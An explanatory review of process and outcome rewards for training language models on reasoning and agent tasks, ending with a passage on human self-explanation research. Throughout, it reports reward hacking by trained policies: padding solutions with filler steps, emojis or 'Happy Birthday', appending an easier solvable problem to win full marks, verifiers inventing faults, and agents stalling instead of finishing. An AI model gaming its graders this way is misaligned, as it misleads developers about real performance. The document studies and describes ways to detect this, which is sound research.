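When the task is to write a proof, rewarding sound reasoning also rewards performance, because a proof is correct only if its steps are sound. The difficulty is then in grading, since a grader can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

DeepSeek dealt with this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Its verifier reads a proof, lists any faults, and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall with small errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs for training, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. But the verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing faults.

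DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward became the product of the two parts (provided it followed the required format):

$$R_{\text{verifier}} = \big(1-|s'-s|\big)\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $s'$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s$ is the mathematicians' score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the verifier's analysis. Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5. A verifier that also gives it 0.5 but invents the faults now earns nothing, while one that finds real faults but judges them too harshly and gives 0 could still earn up to 0.5.

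The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier supplied these ratings, so they may be somewhat inflated. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced human labeling with repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier, and found that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgment.

The model that writes the proofs also assesses them. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the model writes a worthless proof and accurately describes the faults, it earns 0.24, but if it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. This rewards the model for finding and fixing mistakes before it finishes.

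Human experts judged that the model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It reached these results by searching through at least 64 candidate proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times. DeepSeek did not test how much the meta-verifier contributed to these results. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes using the same general approach to train a Nemotron model on 9,597 proof problems, which quickly raised its scores on 133 competition problems graded by GPT-5.5.

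Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProofVerifier* that rewarding a verifier only for its verdict can reinforce bad reasoning. Because the verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect", a random verifier gets the reward half the time. Their verifiers sometimes repeated themselves or went in circles but still gave the right verdict. Training made this behavior more common, and in the failed runs the team examined, the model often broke down within 5 to 10 more updates.

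The team had another model check each trace for such signs and cancel the reward if it found any. They also changed how much long and short responses counted in training. With both changes and a new set of training proofs, their 32-billion-parameter verifier improved from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs. In the failed runs, rewarding right verdicts with bad reasoning held the model back. Guessing may also explain why flawed positives were so common on the multiple-choice test in the FAPO experiment, and why FAPO reduced them least there.

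### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so rewarding proofs that pass the check also rewards sound reasoning. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives a proof in the right format a reward of at least 0.1 if it contains no forbidden constructs, and at least 1 if it also passes Lean's check. The reward rises to 2 if the same proof works for several possible answers. The ban is needed because Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs that lets a file compile with only a warning.

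In Kim and Yun's experiment, adding Lean's step feedback to a reward for whole proofs gained little more than a percentage point on competition problems. FAPO and the rubric reward gained more, which would make sense if much of the benefit of judging reasoning comes from no longer rewarding lucky answers. But the experiments used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

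Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. Someone has to translate the problem first, which Kim and Yun treat as a separate stage from finding the proof. If the translation adds an assumption that no number can satisfy, the theorem is true only because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it that doesn't solve the original problem.

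## Whether a step grader survives being trained against

A grader that chooses well among finished solutions can still fail as a training reward, because training shifts the policy towards whatever the grader scores highly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the policy's outputs move further and further from the text the grader was trained on, so the grader has to extrapolate.

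Researchers mostly test how well a PRM finds errors or ranks solutions. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that neither test shows how the PRM behaves when something optimizes against its scores. DeepSeek gave reward hacking as one reason for dropping PRMs but published no figures, though other teams have.

### Why summed step scores reward padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They rewarded right answers in one run and added PRM scores in another. In the second run, a solution with $K$ steps earned

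$$R = \text{Correct} + \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

where Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $r_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the step scores.

The starting model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training on right answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When PRM scores were added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and dropped further in later passes. Adding an ORM's score instead changed nothing, probably because the answer check already supplied what the ORM was trained to predict.

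The PRM run went wrong because the policy wrote more and more steps. In one published solution, the first five are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". They name parts of a solution without carrying them out, yet the PRM scored them from 0.98 down to 0.93. Later steps, each a single word or an emoji, scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but the whole solution earned 146.42.

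PRM scores lie between 0 and 1, so when they are added up, an extra step never lowers the total. The five opening steps add up to 4.78. A hundred filler steps scored 0.2 each add another 20, while a right answer adds 1. Gao and colleagues multiplied the answer reward by 5 in their runs, but 25 filler steps match that.

These were small models from 2024, and a better PRM would score an emoji below 0.2. But the policy can still exploit any positive score if there is no limit on the number of steps it can write.

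### Limiting the sum

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold from every step's score and caps the result at zero, so it penalizes bad steps but doesn't reward good ones. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, leaving out the last step's score, so the rewards add up to the first step's score. Later work scored a solution by its lowest step score.

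The table applies each rule to the five steps above, first alone and then with a hundred extra steps. The Clip threshold of 0.9 is only an example.

| Rule | Five steps | With 100 extra steps at 0.2 | With 100 extra steps at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 24.78 | 102.78 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Clip | 0 | −70 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

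Averaging step scores still rewards padding if the padding scores well. Gao and colleagues found that when they repeated the last sentence of a correct solution many times, dividing by length could favor the padded version. Clip, Delta and the minimum never reward extra steps in this example. They don't penalize high-scoring padding either, so training doesn't push the policy to remove it.

Delta distinguishes between steps, though its total doesn't show this. From any step before the last, the remaining step rewards add up to that step's own score, so a filler step scored 0.2 still gets a lower return than a useful one scored 0.9.

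Training with Clip alone gave 30.3% accuracy, Delta alone 30.7%, and both together 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the answer reward. The corrections prevented the damage, but the PRM added less than one point over the answer reward. Normalizing the step scores, as the process version of GRPO does, only delayed the damage, with accuracy falling from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

### Training on the worst step

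Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed a mismatch between the two uses of a PRM. People who select solutions often score each one by its weakest step, while standard reinforcement learning adds the step rewards up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. In practice they used a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight:

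$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A low $T$ concentrates the weight on the lowest score. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, a step scoring 0.2 added to the five good steps gets 99.7% of the weight.

A process reward model (PRM) trained on OpenAI's human labels was better than majority voting at choosing among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem (62.6% correct versus 57.4%). But when a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained on the sum of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. The PRM gave high scores to steps that planned the solution and low scores to flawed attempts to carry it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

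With the minimum, the same PRM worked about as well as checking answers. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests. In the last column, the policy also received an answer reward on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer check | PRM | PRM and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
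| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with a PRM also matched the accuracy of the answer-check runs on MATH in about 30% as many training steps. The largest gain, a five-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less reliable because nine tenths of it comes from one 40-problem test, where accuracy was 82.5% with a PRM and 60.0% without. The smaller leads for the other two models are spread more evenly across tests.

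These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. With the PRM as the only reward, the policy began to hack it at around step 270, and some form of this happened in every such experiment. The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless remark gets a high score even when it is the entire solution. Taking the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because the solution contains no bad step.

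In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy with the minimum of a process reward model's step scores as its only reward. The policy soon earned the maximum reward, while its accuracy fell to zero.

Rewarding checked answers made training more stable but didn't guarantee stability. In a run that combined these rewards with doubled process rewards, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, some solutions with right answers had become long and highly repetitive. They passed the answer check, and the PRM's training data contained nothing like them. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions no answer reward, but the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

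### Graders that write out their judgments

Cheng and colleagues hoped a grader that reasons in words would avoid some of these failures. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built one with 14 billion parameters in *ScalePRM*. It explains its judgment of each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. To make training labels without an answer key, they had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times and took the majority judgment on each step.

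A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the grader's final verdict averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for the same policy trained on checked answers. It led on all six tests when scores were averaged over 16 attempts per problem. With a version of the grader that judged the steps without writing explanations, the average was only 44.1%. The 47.4% average is a good result for a learned grader, though the grader also brought in knowledge from a much larger model. The policy received one reward per solution, so it had no step scores to accumulate.

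That reward worked only with strict format rules. Without them, the policy attempted the problem and then added a different problem that it could solve. The grader assessed the added problem and gave full marks. Reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Rahman and colleagues also tried using the step judgments directly in the reward, and the policy exploited this by writing either more steps or fewer. One reward gave 60% of its weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. Under it, a problem that had taken 19 steps early in training later took 39, with simple additions split into several lines. If two steps are wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 89% to 95% even though the reasoning is no better.

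Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution could therefore earn at most 0.1, while a single-step solution could earn 1. The policy put everything into one step, and the grader usually marked the first part of that step as correct.

The variant that scored best on three of the tests used the judgments only to withhold updates, so it didn't reinforce steps judged wrong in successful solutions or discourage steps judged right in failed ones. It averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for training on the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the model also padded its solutions, and the grader found few of the mistakes in these long solutions.

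Majority voting produced good labels but failed as a direct reward. When the team rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, accuracy collapsed after 150 training steps because the policy gave the same wrong answer every time.

### Letting the checked answer limit the step reward

Several methods from 2026 keep the grader but restrict when its scores count. Agrawal and colleagues designed VeriGate to use step scores only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. The averages below, from their comparisons on six tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, show how much this restriction, or gate, matters.

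| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% | |
| Step scores multiplied together | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Step scores summed from each step onward | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Adding the gate moved both ways of combining the scores from worse than the answer check to better than it. The gate made far more difference than the choice between the two. But the gain over the answer check is a modest three points, and 2.1 of those come from the AMC competition problems.

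VeriGate also compares the step totals within each group of solutions, so a habit that raises all of them equally isn't rewarded. This comparison doesn't remove the incentive to write more steps. Suppose two failed solutions have five and ten steps, and every step scores 0.9. The first step's total is 4.5 in the shorter solution and 9.0 in the longer one, so training favors the longer one. The gate limits the harm by applying this reward only to groups with no correct answer.

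Those groups come from hard problems, where PRMs are less reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues used step scores on every problem, but from each wrong solution's score they subtracted the average for wrong solutions. In one of their examples, the policy has to maximize an expression in four positive variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, when the correct maximum is about 0.81. The steps are orderly, so the solution scores 0.736, but the wrong solutions average 0.643, so its bonus is only 0.093. The method also averages over the steps, so a solution can't get a large total by adding more of them.

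Without the centering, the method did worse on MATH than outcome-only training. Some of the gain also came from a separate penalty for fluctuating step scores, and removing it lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 71.8%. With four solutions per problem, centering only the wrong solutions gave 74.1% accuracy, while subtracting the average of the whole group, right and wrong, gave 63.8%.

Other teams apply the opposite condition and reward good steps only when the answer is right. *ReCode* (2025) rewards steps only when the program passes its tests, and *StructReward* (2026) multiplies its step reward by answer correctness. A wrong solution therefore earns no step reward, however many plausible steps it contains.

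*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) tested such a gate on proof problems. A wrong solution earned 0, and a correct one earned between 0.7 and 1, depending on a language model's rating of the reasoning. Accuracy was 45.7% with the gate and 39.1% without it, but the test set had only about 46 problems, so the difference is three problems. More usefully, the paper reports that without the gate, 34% of wrong solutions received a rating of at least 3 out of 5.

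This gate fails when the model gets almost nothing right, because the step reward then almost never applies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that gating stopped a model from raising its reward by getting worse, but recommends starting with partial credit, easier problems or imitation training if the model rarely succeeds. VeriGate is the better choice when the policy lacks feedback on problems it can't yet solve, and the opposite gate is better when training needs to distinguish sound solutions from lucky ones.

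### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning sign is a process reward that rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, this happened when step scores replaced the answer check. Cheng and colleagues detected this pattern in their PRM-only runs because they kept checking answers without using the results as rewards. A trainer with even a small answer key can run the same check on problems held back from training.

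Rahman and colleagues' results show that a sharp rise or fall in step count should raise suspicion. Length and repetition can give an earlier warning than accuracy, but in Cheng and colleagues' run the warning came only four training steps before the collapse. Monitoring therefore has to be automatic, run at every update, and include solutions with right answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques whose responses became very long and repeated the same critique over and over, while its process reward rose and its outcome reward fell.

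A second grader not used in training can also expose hacking. Agrawal and colleagues compared two policies that each answered just under 2% of hard problems correctly. The policy trained directly on one PRM's scores scored 0.51 on that PRM and 0.03 on another, while the VeriGate policy scored 0.20 and 0.14 on the same two PRMs. The first policy had evidently learned to write steps that one grader scores highly.

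But two graders may make the same mistakes, so a trainer also needs fresh human labels. Rahman and colleagues labeled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The automatic labels agreed with the human ones on 89% of steps when set by majority vote, and on 76% when set by a single check. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a large drop in agreement. But they made this comparison on solutions used to build the grader, before the policy had trained against it. To detect hacking, people would have to keep labeling solutions from the current policy as training continues. On tasks with no answer key, this may be the only reliable check.

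## How task length and stage of training change the result

An outcome reward avoids the need for step graders, which can be unreliable, but it provides only one score per solution, however long it is. On a task with dozens of steps, most solutions may fail, and each score covers many good and bad steps.

### How success falls with length

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and one failed step ruins the result. The chance of success is then $p^n$. At $p = 0.95$, the chance is 77% for five steps and 4.6% for 60 steps.

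GRPO learns from a right-or-wrong reward only when a group contains both successes and failures. If each solution succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of getting such a mixed group from $G$ solutions is

$$1-q^G-(1-q)^G$$

The table applies both formulas to groups of eight.

| Chance that a step succeeds | Success, 5 steps | Mixed groups, 5 steps | Success, 60 steps | Mixed groups, 60 steps |
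|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 33% | 55% | 99% |
| 95% | 77% | 87% | 4.6% | 31% |
| 90% | 59% | 98% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A longer task can help a policy learn if the policy is already accurate. A policy that gets 99% of its steps right nearly always solves the short task, so it learns more often from the long one. But at 90%, it learns from only about one group in 70 on the long task.

Even when a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within a solution. If one of eight solutions succeeds, every token in it gets an advantage of +2.65, and every token in the other seven gets −0.38. At $p=0.95$, a failed 60-step solution has about 57 good steps and three bad ones on average, and GRPO discourages all of them equally. Its updates still favor good steps when averaged over many groups, but this takes a lot of samples.

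Real tasks can be more forgiving than this, because a policy may notice a mistake and repair it.

### The critical horizon

Emadi (2026) worked out in *The Critical Horizon* how many final results it takes to tell whether an early step was good. The same mathematics applies to factories, where a defect found at the end of the line could have come from any of a hundred stages.

Let $\Delta^2$ measure how much the state of a solution differs after a good step and after a bad one. Emadi assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of this difference, with $\eta$ below 1. If $H-t$ steps remain, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is left in the final result. A test whose rates of false alarms and missed errors add up to at most $\epsilon$ then needs at least this many independent solutions:

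$$N \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

For example, suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it. Then $\eta = (1-2\times0.05)^2 = 0.81$. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 23 solutions if five steps remain and about 2.5 million if 60 remain. The critical horizon is the largest number of remaining steps for which a given number of solutions meets the bound. In this example, it is about 55 steps for one million solutions, and doubling the number of solutions adds only about three steps.

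Checking the work partway through helps because a step's effect then only has to show up at the next check. One accurate check in the middle of the 60 steps lowers the worst-case bound from 2.5 million solutions to about 4,500, and two evenly spaced checks lower it to about 550. So a developer may not need to grade every step.

Jia and colleagues' theorem is more favorable because it assumes good coverage, which Emadi points out gets exponentially worse as chains get longer.

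Jia and colleagues bound the loss in final performance, whereas Emadi bounds the difficulty of identifying a bad step. If later steps erase almost all the effects of a mistake, overlooking it barely lowers performance, though the trace still contains a false line. If the mistake is permanent, the loss can be large and still hard to detect. In the 60-step calculation at $p=0.95$, a bad first step lowers the chance of success from 4.8% to zero, but it takes dozens of attempts to detect this from results alone.

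Emadi's bound applies only to tests that rely on final results. A model that can already do arithmetic can reject "6 × 8 = 46" without checking a final result. Emadi also leaves estimating $\eta$ from data to future work, so the formula doesn't yet give a horizon for a particular language model.

### Sampling more attempts

If too few groups are mixed, a developer can sample larger groups instead of adding step rewards. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that this is often enough. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps by writing and running code over dozens of turns. They rewarded the agent only if it passed every test at the end.

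When a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task, 34% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Earlier teams used groups of eight or fewer on this benchmark, and some dropped the hardest tasks because they found them harmful. Pu and colleagues kept these tasks, and their agent completed 86.9% of the normal test set, more than 50 percentage points above the untrained model. It topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. A similar method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by 16.6 points.

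This result is the best evidence here that long tasks don't require step rewards. But the recipe also included a penalty for drifting from the original model and a rule against reusing old samples, and the other systems on the leaderboard used different models and software. The result shows that outcome rewards can work well on long tasks, but we can't tell from it whether a good step reward would have helped.

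Larger groups also become impractical when success is very rare. For 80% of groups to contain both successes and failures, each group needs about 32 samples at a 5% success rate, but about 900 at the 0.2% rate in the table.

Emadi is more pessimistic about extra samples, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is $\rho$, then $W$ attempts count as only $W/(1+(W-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which cannot exceed $1/\rho$. On grade-school problems the correlation was about 0.49, so even a large number of attempts counted as only about two. This limit matters for learning something that holds across many problems. Larger groups are still more likely to contain both successes and failures, because separately sampled attempts are independent once the prompt is fixed.

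Step rewards can also fail to provide a training signal. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that these rewards help a model learn from a group of failed attempts only if some attempts got further than others. In software repair, many capable models passed none of the hidden tests on any early attempt, so rewarding the share of tests passed gave every attempt the same score.

In a theorem-proving experiment by Li and Shi, rewarding steps made learning faster and more reliable but did not improve the final result. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model credit whenever Lean confirmed that a step had reduced what remained to be proved. The model reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 for outcome reward alone. Both versions ended at 100%, excluding one of the five outcome-only runs, which broke down.

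On command-line tasks, a penalty for destructive commands cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while success stayed at around 10%. In a separate test without any outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid penalties is to do nothing.

### A process reward for video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) compared outcome and process rewards on tasks of different lengths in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using 716 tasks from 43 films, and tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from six other films. Each task required the model to choose shots, order them, trim them, or finish an edit by adding dialogue, music and transitions. The finishing task, called Fine Cut, took by far the most turns.

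Each training run lasted 50 updates, with 16 tasks per update and eight attempts per task. For the process reward, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers averaged three such judgments. A turn earned +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or a real improvement to the edit, and −1 for an error or pointless repetition. The grader was given the model's actions and their results but not its separate reasoning, so the scores measured the quality of the actions rather than the logical soundness of the reasoning.

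The advantage for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

One run kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout. Another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30, setting it to $0.5\,[1-(u-20)/10]^3$ at update $u$. By update 25, it was down to 0.06.

| Task | Turns under outcome reward | Untrained | Outcome reward | Fixed process reward | Faded process reward |
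|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 35 | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 32 | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 38 | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 65 | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 45 | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

(The 0.46 is calculated from the other scores in its column.)

The fixed process reward beat the outcome reward on Fine Cut but did worse on the other three tasks. It made the model worse at choosing shots than it was before training. The faded reward did best overall, and almost 90% of its lead over the outcome reward came from Fine Cut.

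The fixed reward failed because the model kept gathering information and often never finished. In the final tests, 44.1% of attempts under the fixed reward ran out of budget, compared with 0.3% under outcome reward and 6.2% under the faded reward. During training with the fixed reward, process reward kept rising after update 30 while outcome reward fell. Fan and colleagues note that unproductive exploration may contain no clearly invalid step. A grader that judges each turn separately will usually rate one more look at the footage as reasonable.

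Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut benefited because its attempts mixed good and bad turns, which an outcome reward can't separate. In the untrained model's attempts, 17% of Fine Cut turns were good and 36% were bad, while on the other tasks 43% to 55% were good and 9% to 12% were bad.

This explanation is plausible, but Fine Cut differs from the other tasks in more than length. It had the lowest starting score and required more complicated tools. A Gemini model alone scored Fine Cut, while fixed formulas scored the choosing and ordering tasks. A different Gemini model produced the process scores used in training, and the two may share some biases, which would raise the score of a policy trained on those process scores.

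The researchers also trained each version only once. The faded run started from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two share their early training. That makes the effect of fading easier to isolate, but a lucky start would have helped both runs.

Some forms of more detailed feedback didn't help. The team also trained the model to imitate, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that was given extra information. When the copy was given reference answers, the trained model's overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. When the copy was given suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044. These runs used only one attempt per task, so the model also had less experience to learn from.

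### When to fade out a process reward

Fading out a process reward makes sense when it teaches useful habits but conflicts with the final goal. In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu and colleagues prove that maximizing a process reward is safe only if the actions with the highest total process reward are always among the best for the final result. Even a tie between a good action and a worse one can break this condition. For example, if a video-editing agent earns as much process reward for looking at more footage as for finishing the edit, the process reward does not favor finishing.

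Removing the process reward ends its conflict with the outcome reward and may leave the habits it taught in place. The video-editing policy whose process reward was faded out still viewed 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the outcome-trained policy, and it usually finished.

A step reward that doesn't conflict with the final objective may not need to be faded out during training. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving experiment, the model took 5.3 rounds to reach 90% success when they faded the step reward and 4.4 when they kept it. A proof has to clear all its remaining goals anyway, and Lean checks each one exactly, so the model had little to exploit.

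Process rewards sometimes help more later in training than at the start. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes training an agent to analyze data. With outcome reward alone, the agent's outputs became less varied, and its reward stopped rising after 200 training steps. With process rewards, it kept improving and ended with higher accuracy on two benchmarks (78.7% and 64.8%). The video-editing runs lasted only 50 updates, too few to show whether training with an outcome reward would have stalled later.

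Emadi proposes changing how step scores are combined as the policy improves. Training would first maximize the expected number of correct steps, then shift towards maximizing the probability that every step is correct. For 60 independent steps, each correct with probability $p$, the second goal gives a training signal $p^{59}$ times as strong as the first. That is about 5% at $p=0.95$ but 55% at $p=0.99$, where the policy can learn from the stricter goal. FAPO makes a similar shift without a schedule, as sound solutions become more common.

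Zhao and colleagues chose their fading window after seeing the fixed run decline. A developer working on a new task wouldn't know the right window in advance and would have to watch for the usual signs of reward hacking.

### Whether weaker models gain more

Step rewards might help weak models most, because weak models rarely succeed by themselves. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by changing a model's starting skill and keeping everything else the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. Before reinforcement learning, they taught one copy the solution and trained another to avoid it. The step reward gave partial credit for five key parts of the solution, as judged by a language model.

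| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The step reward greatly improved the unmodified model but barely changed the one that already knew the solution. The suppressed model learned to earn partial credit but never reached the answer. So the reward helped most when the model already succeeded on rare occasions. The test used the same problem as the training, with a grader built for that problem, so we can't infer from the 92.2% how much a general step grader would help on new problems.

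Starting skill is also easy to confuse with model size. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the exact words. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterward. The slightly larger Qwen3-8B never produced it before training and never learned it.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares three model sizes on TravelPlanner, where an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary that must meet many requirements. One reward gave credit only for a fully successful plan, another gave partial credit, and a third shifted during training from partial credit to credit only for full success. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test tasks.

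| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Full success only | Partial credit | Partial credit, then full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

The gradual change was best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest, though the smallest model's scores are so close that the differences could easily be due to chance. With partial credit, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7%. It fell less, to 38.7%, when the model was rewarded only for full success. All of these rewards were based on the finished plan, so the experiment tests partial credit for results and only indirectly tests rewarding steps.

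The comparison between models also doesn't separate model size from task difficulty. The largest model started with nearly three times the success rate of the smallest, so the same tasks were easier for it, and an all-or-nothing reward gave it more to learn from.

Comparing results between studies is even harder. Palandye and colleagues' small policy gained more than FAPO's much larger one, but the two studies also used different tasks and sources of step feedback. VeriGate helped its smaller model more than its larger one, while VPPO helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters about equally. The same grader also has a larger advantage over a small policy than over a large one, so a bigger gain for the small policy may mean only that it learned more from the grader. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare models of different sizes on tasks that each solves equally often,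 using a grader that is equally accurate on each model's solutions.

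## What explaining to oneself does for human learners, and when it fails

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied whether students learn more when they explain material to themselves. They count an explanation only if it adds something the material leaves out, such as the reason for a step. Rewording a sentence or listing the steps one took doesn't count. The student is also the intended audience, which distinguishes self-explanation from teaching a classmate.

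### Good and poor students

In *Self-explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) observed eight college students learning mechanics from a physics textbook. The students read the prose sections, talked aloud while studying three worked examples, and then solved problems from the end of the chapter. A worked example shows how to solve a problem but often omits the reasons for its steps, such as why to treat a knot as the body on which the forces act.

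Four of the students averaged 82% on the problems, and the other four averaged 46%. The higher-scoring four had produced 15.3 self-explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the others. The higher scorers' explanations often added the conditions under which a step applies.

Other researchers found the same link, called the self-explanation effect, in students who were learning to program or solving algebra word problems. But the link could also arise because students who understand more have more to say. To find out whether explaining causes learning, researchers had to get some students to explain and compare them with others.

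### Asking students to explain

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) ran an experiment with 24 eighth graders who had never taken a biology course. All read a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Fourteen explained each sentence aloud after reading it, and the other ten read the passage twice.

The students took the same kind of test before and after. The easiest questions covered facts stated in a single sentence of the passage. The hardest required inferences, such as why a hole in the septum, the wall that divides the heart, would make the body's oxygen supply less efficient. Students had to infer the septum's purpose because the passage doesn't state it.

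Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the group that explained and by 22 points in the group that reread. On the two hardest kinds of question, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

The researchers also worked out how each student thought blood flows. Many began with a single loop from the heart to the body and back. In the correct model, blood makes two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body, and passes through the heart each time. Eight of the 14 students who explained ended up with the correct model. Of the ten who reread, one had it from the start and two of the other nine ended up with it. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

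Students who explained more also learned more. The researchers compared four students who averaged 87 explanations with four who averaged 29. All four in the first group reached the correct model, but only one in the second did. As in the 1989 study, the students themselves determined how much they explained, which weakens the comparison. However, general ability doesn't seem to account for the gains. Among the students who explained, the five with the highest school achievement scores and the five with the lowest improved by about the same amount.

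The experimenter also asked the explaining group follow-up questions when an answer was vague, and at 22 points in the passage asked them what some part of the system was for. Many of the hardest test questions depended on knowing what the parts were for, so the experimenter's questions may have shown students what to pay attention to.

These students also studied for 2 hours and 5 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour and 6 minutes for those who reread. The students who reread gained more per hour of study, about 20 points compared with 15. A third or fourth reading would probably have added less than the first two, so we can't tell how the students who reread would have done with equal time.

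### Three ways explaining might help

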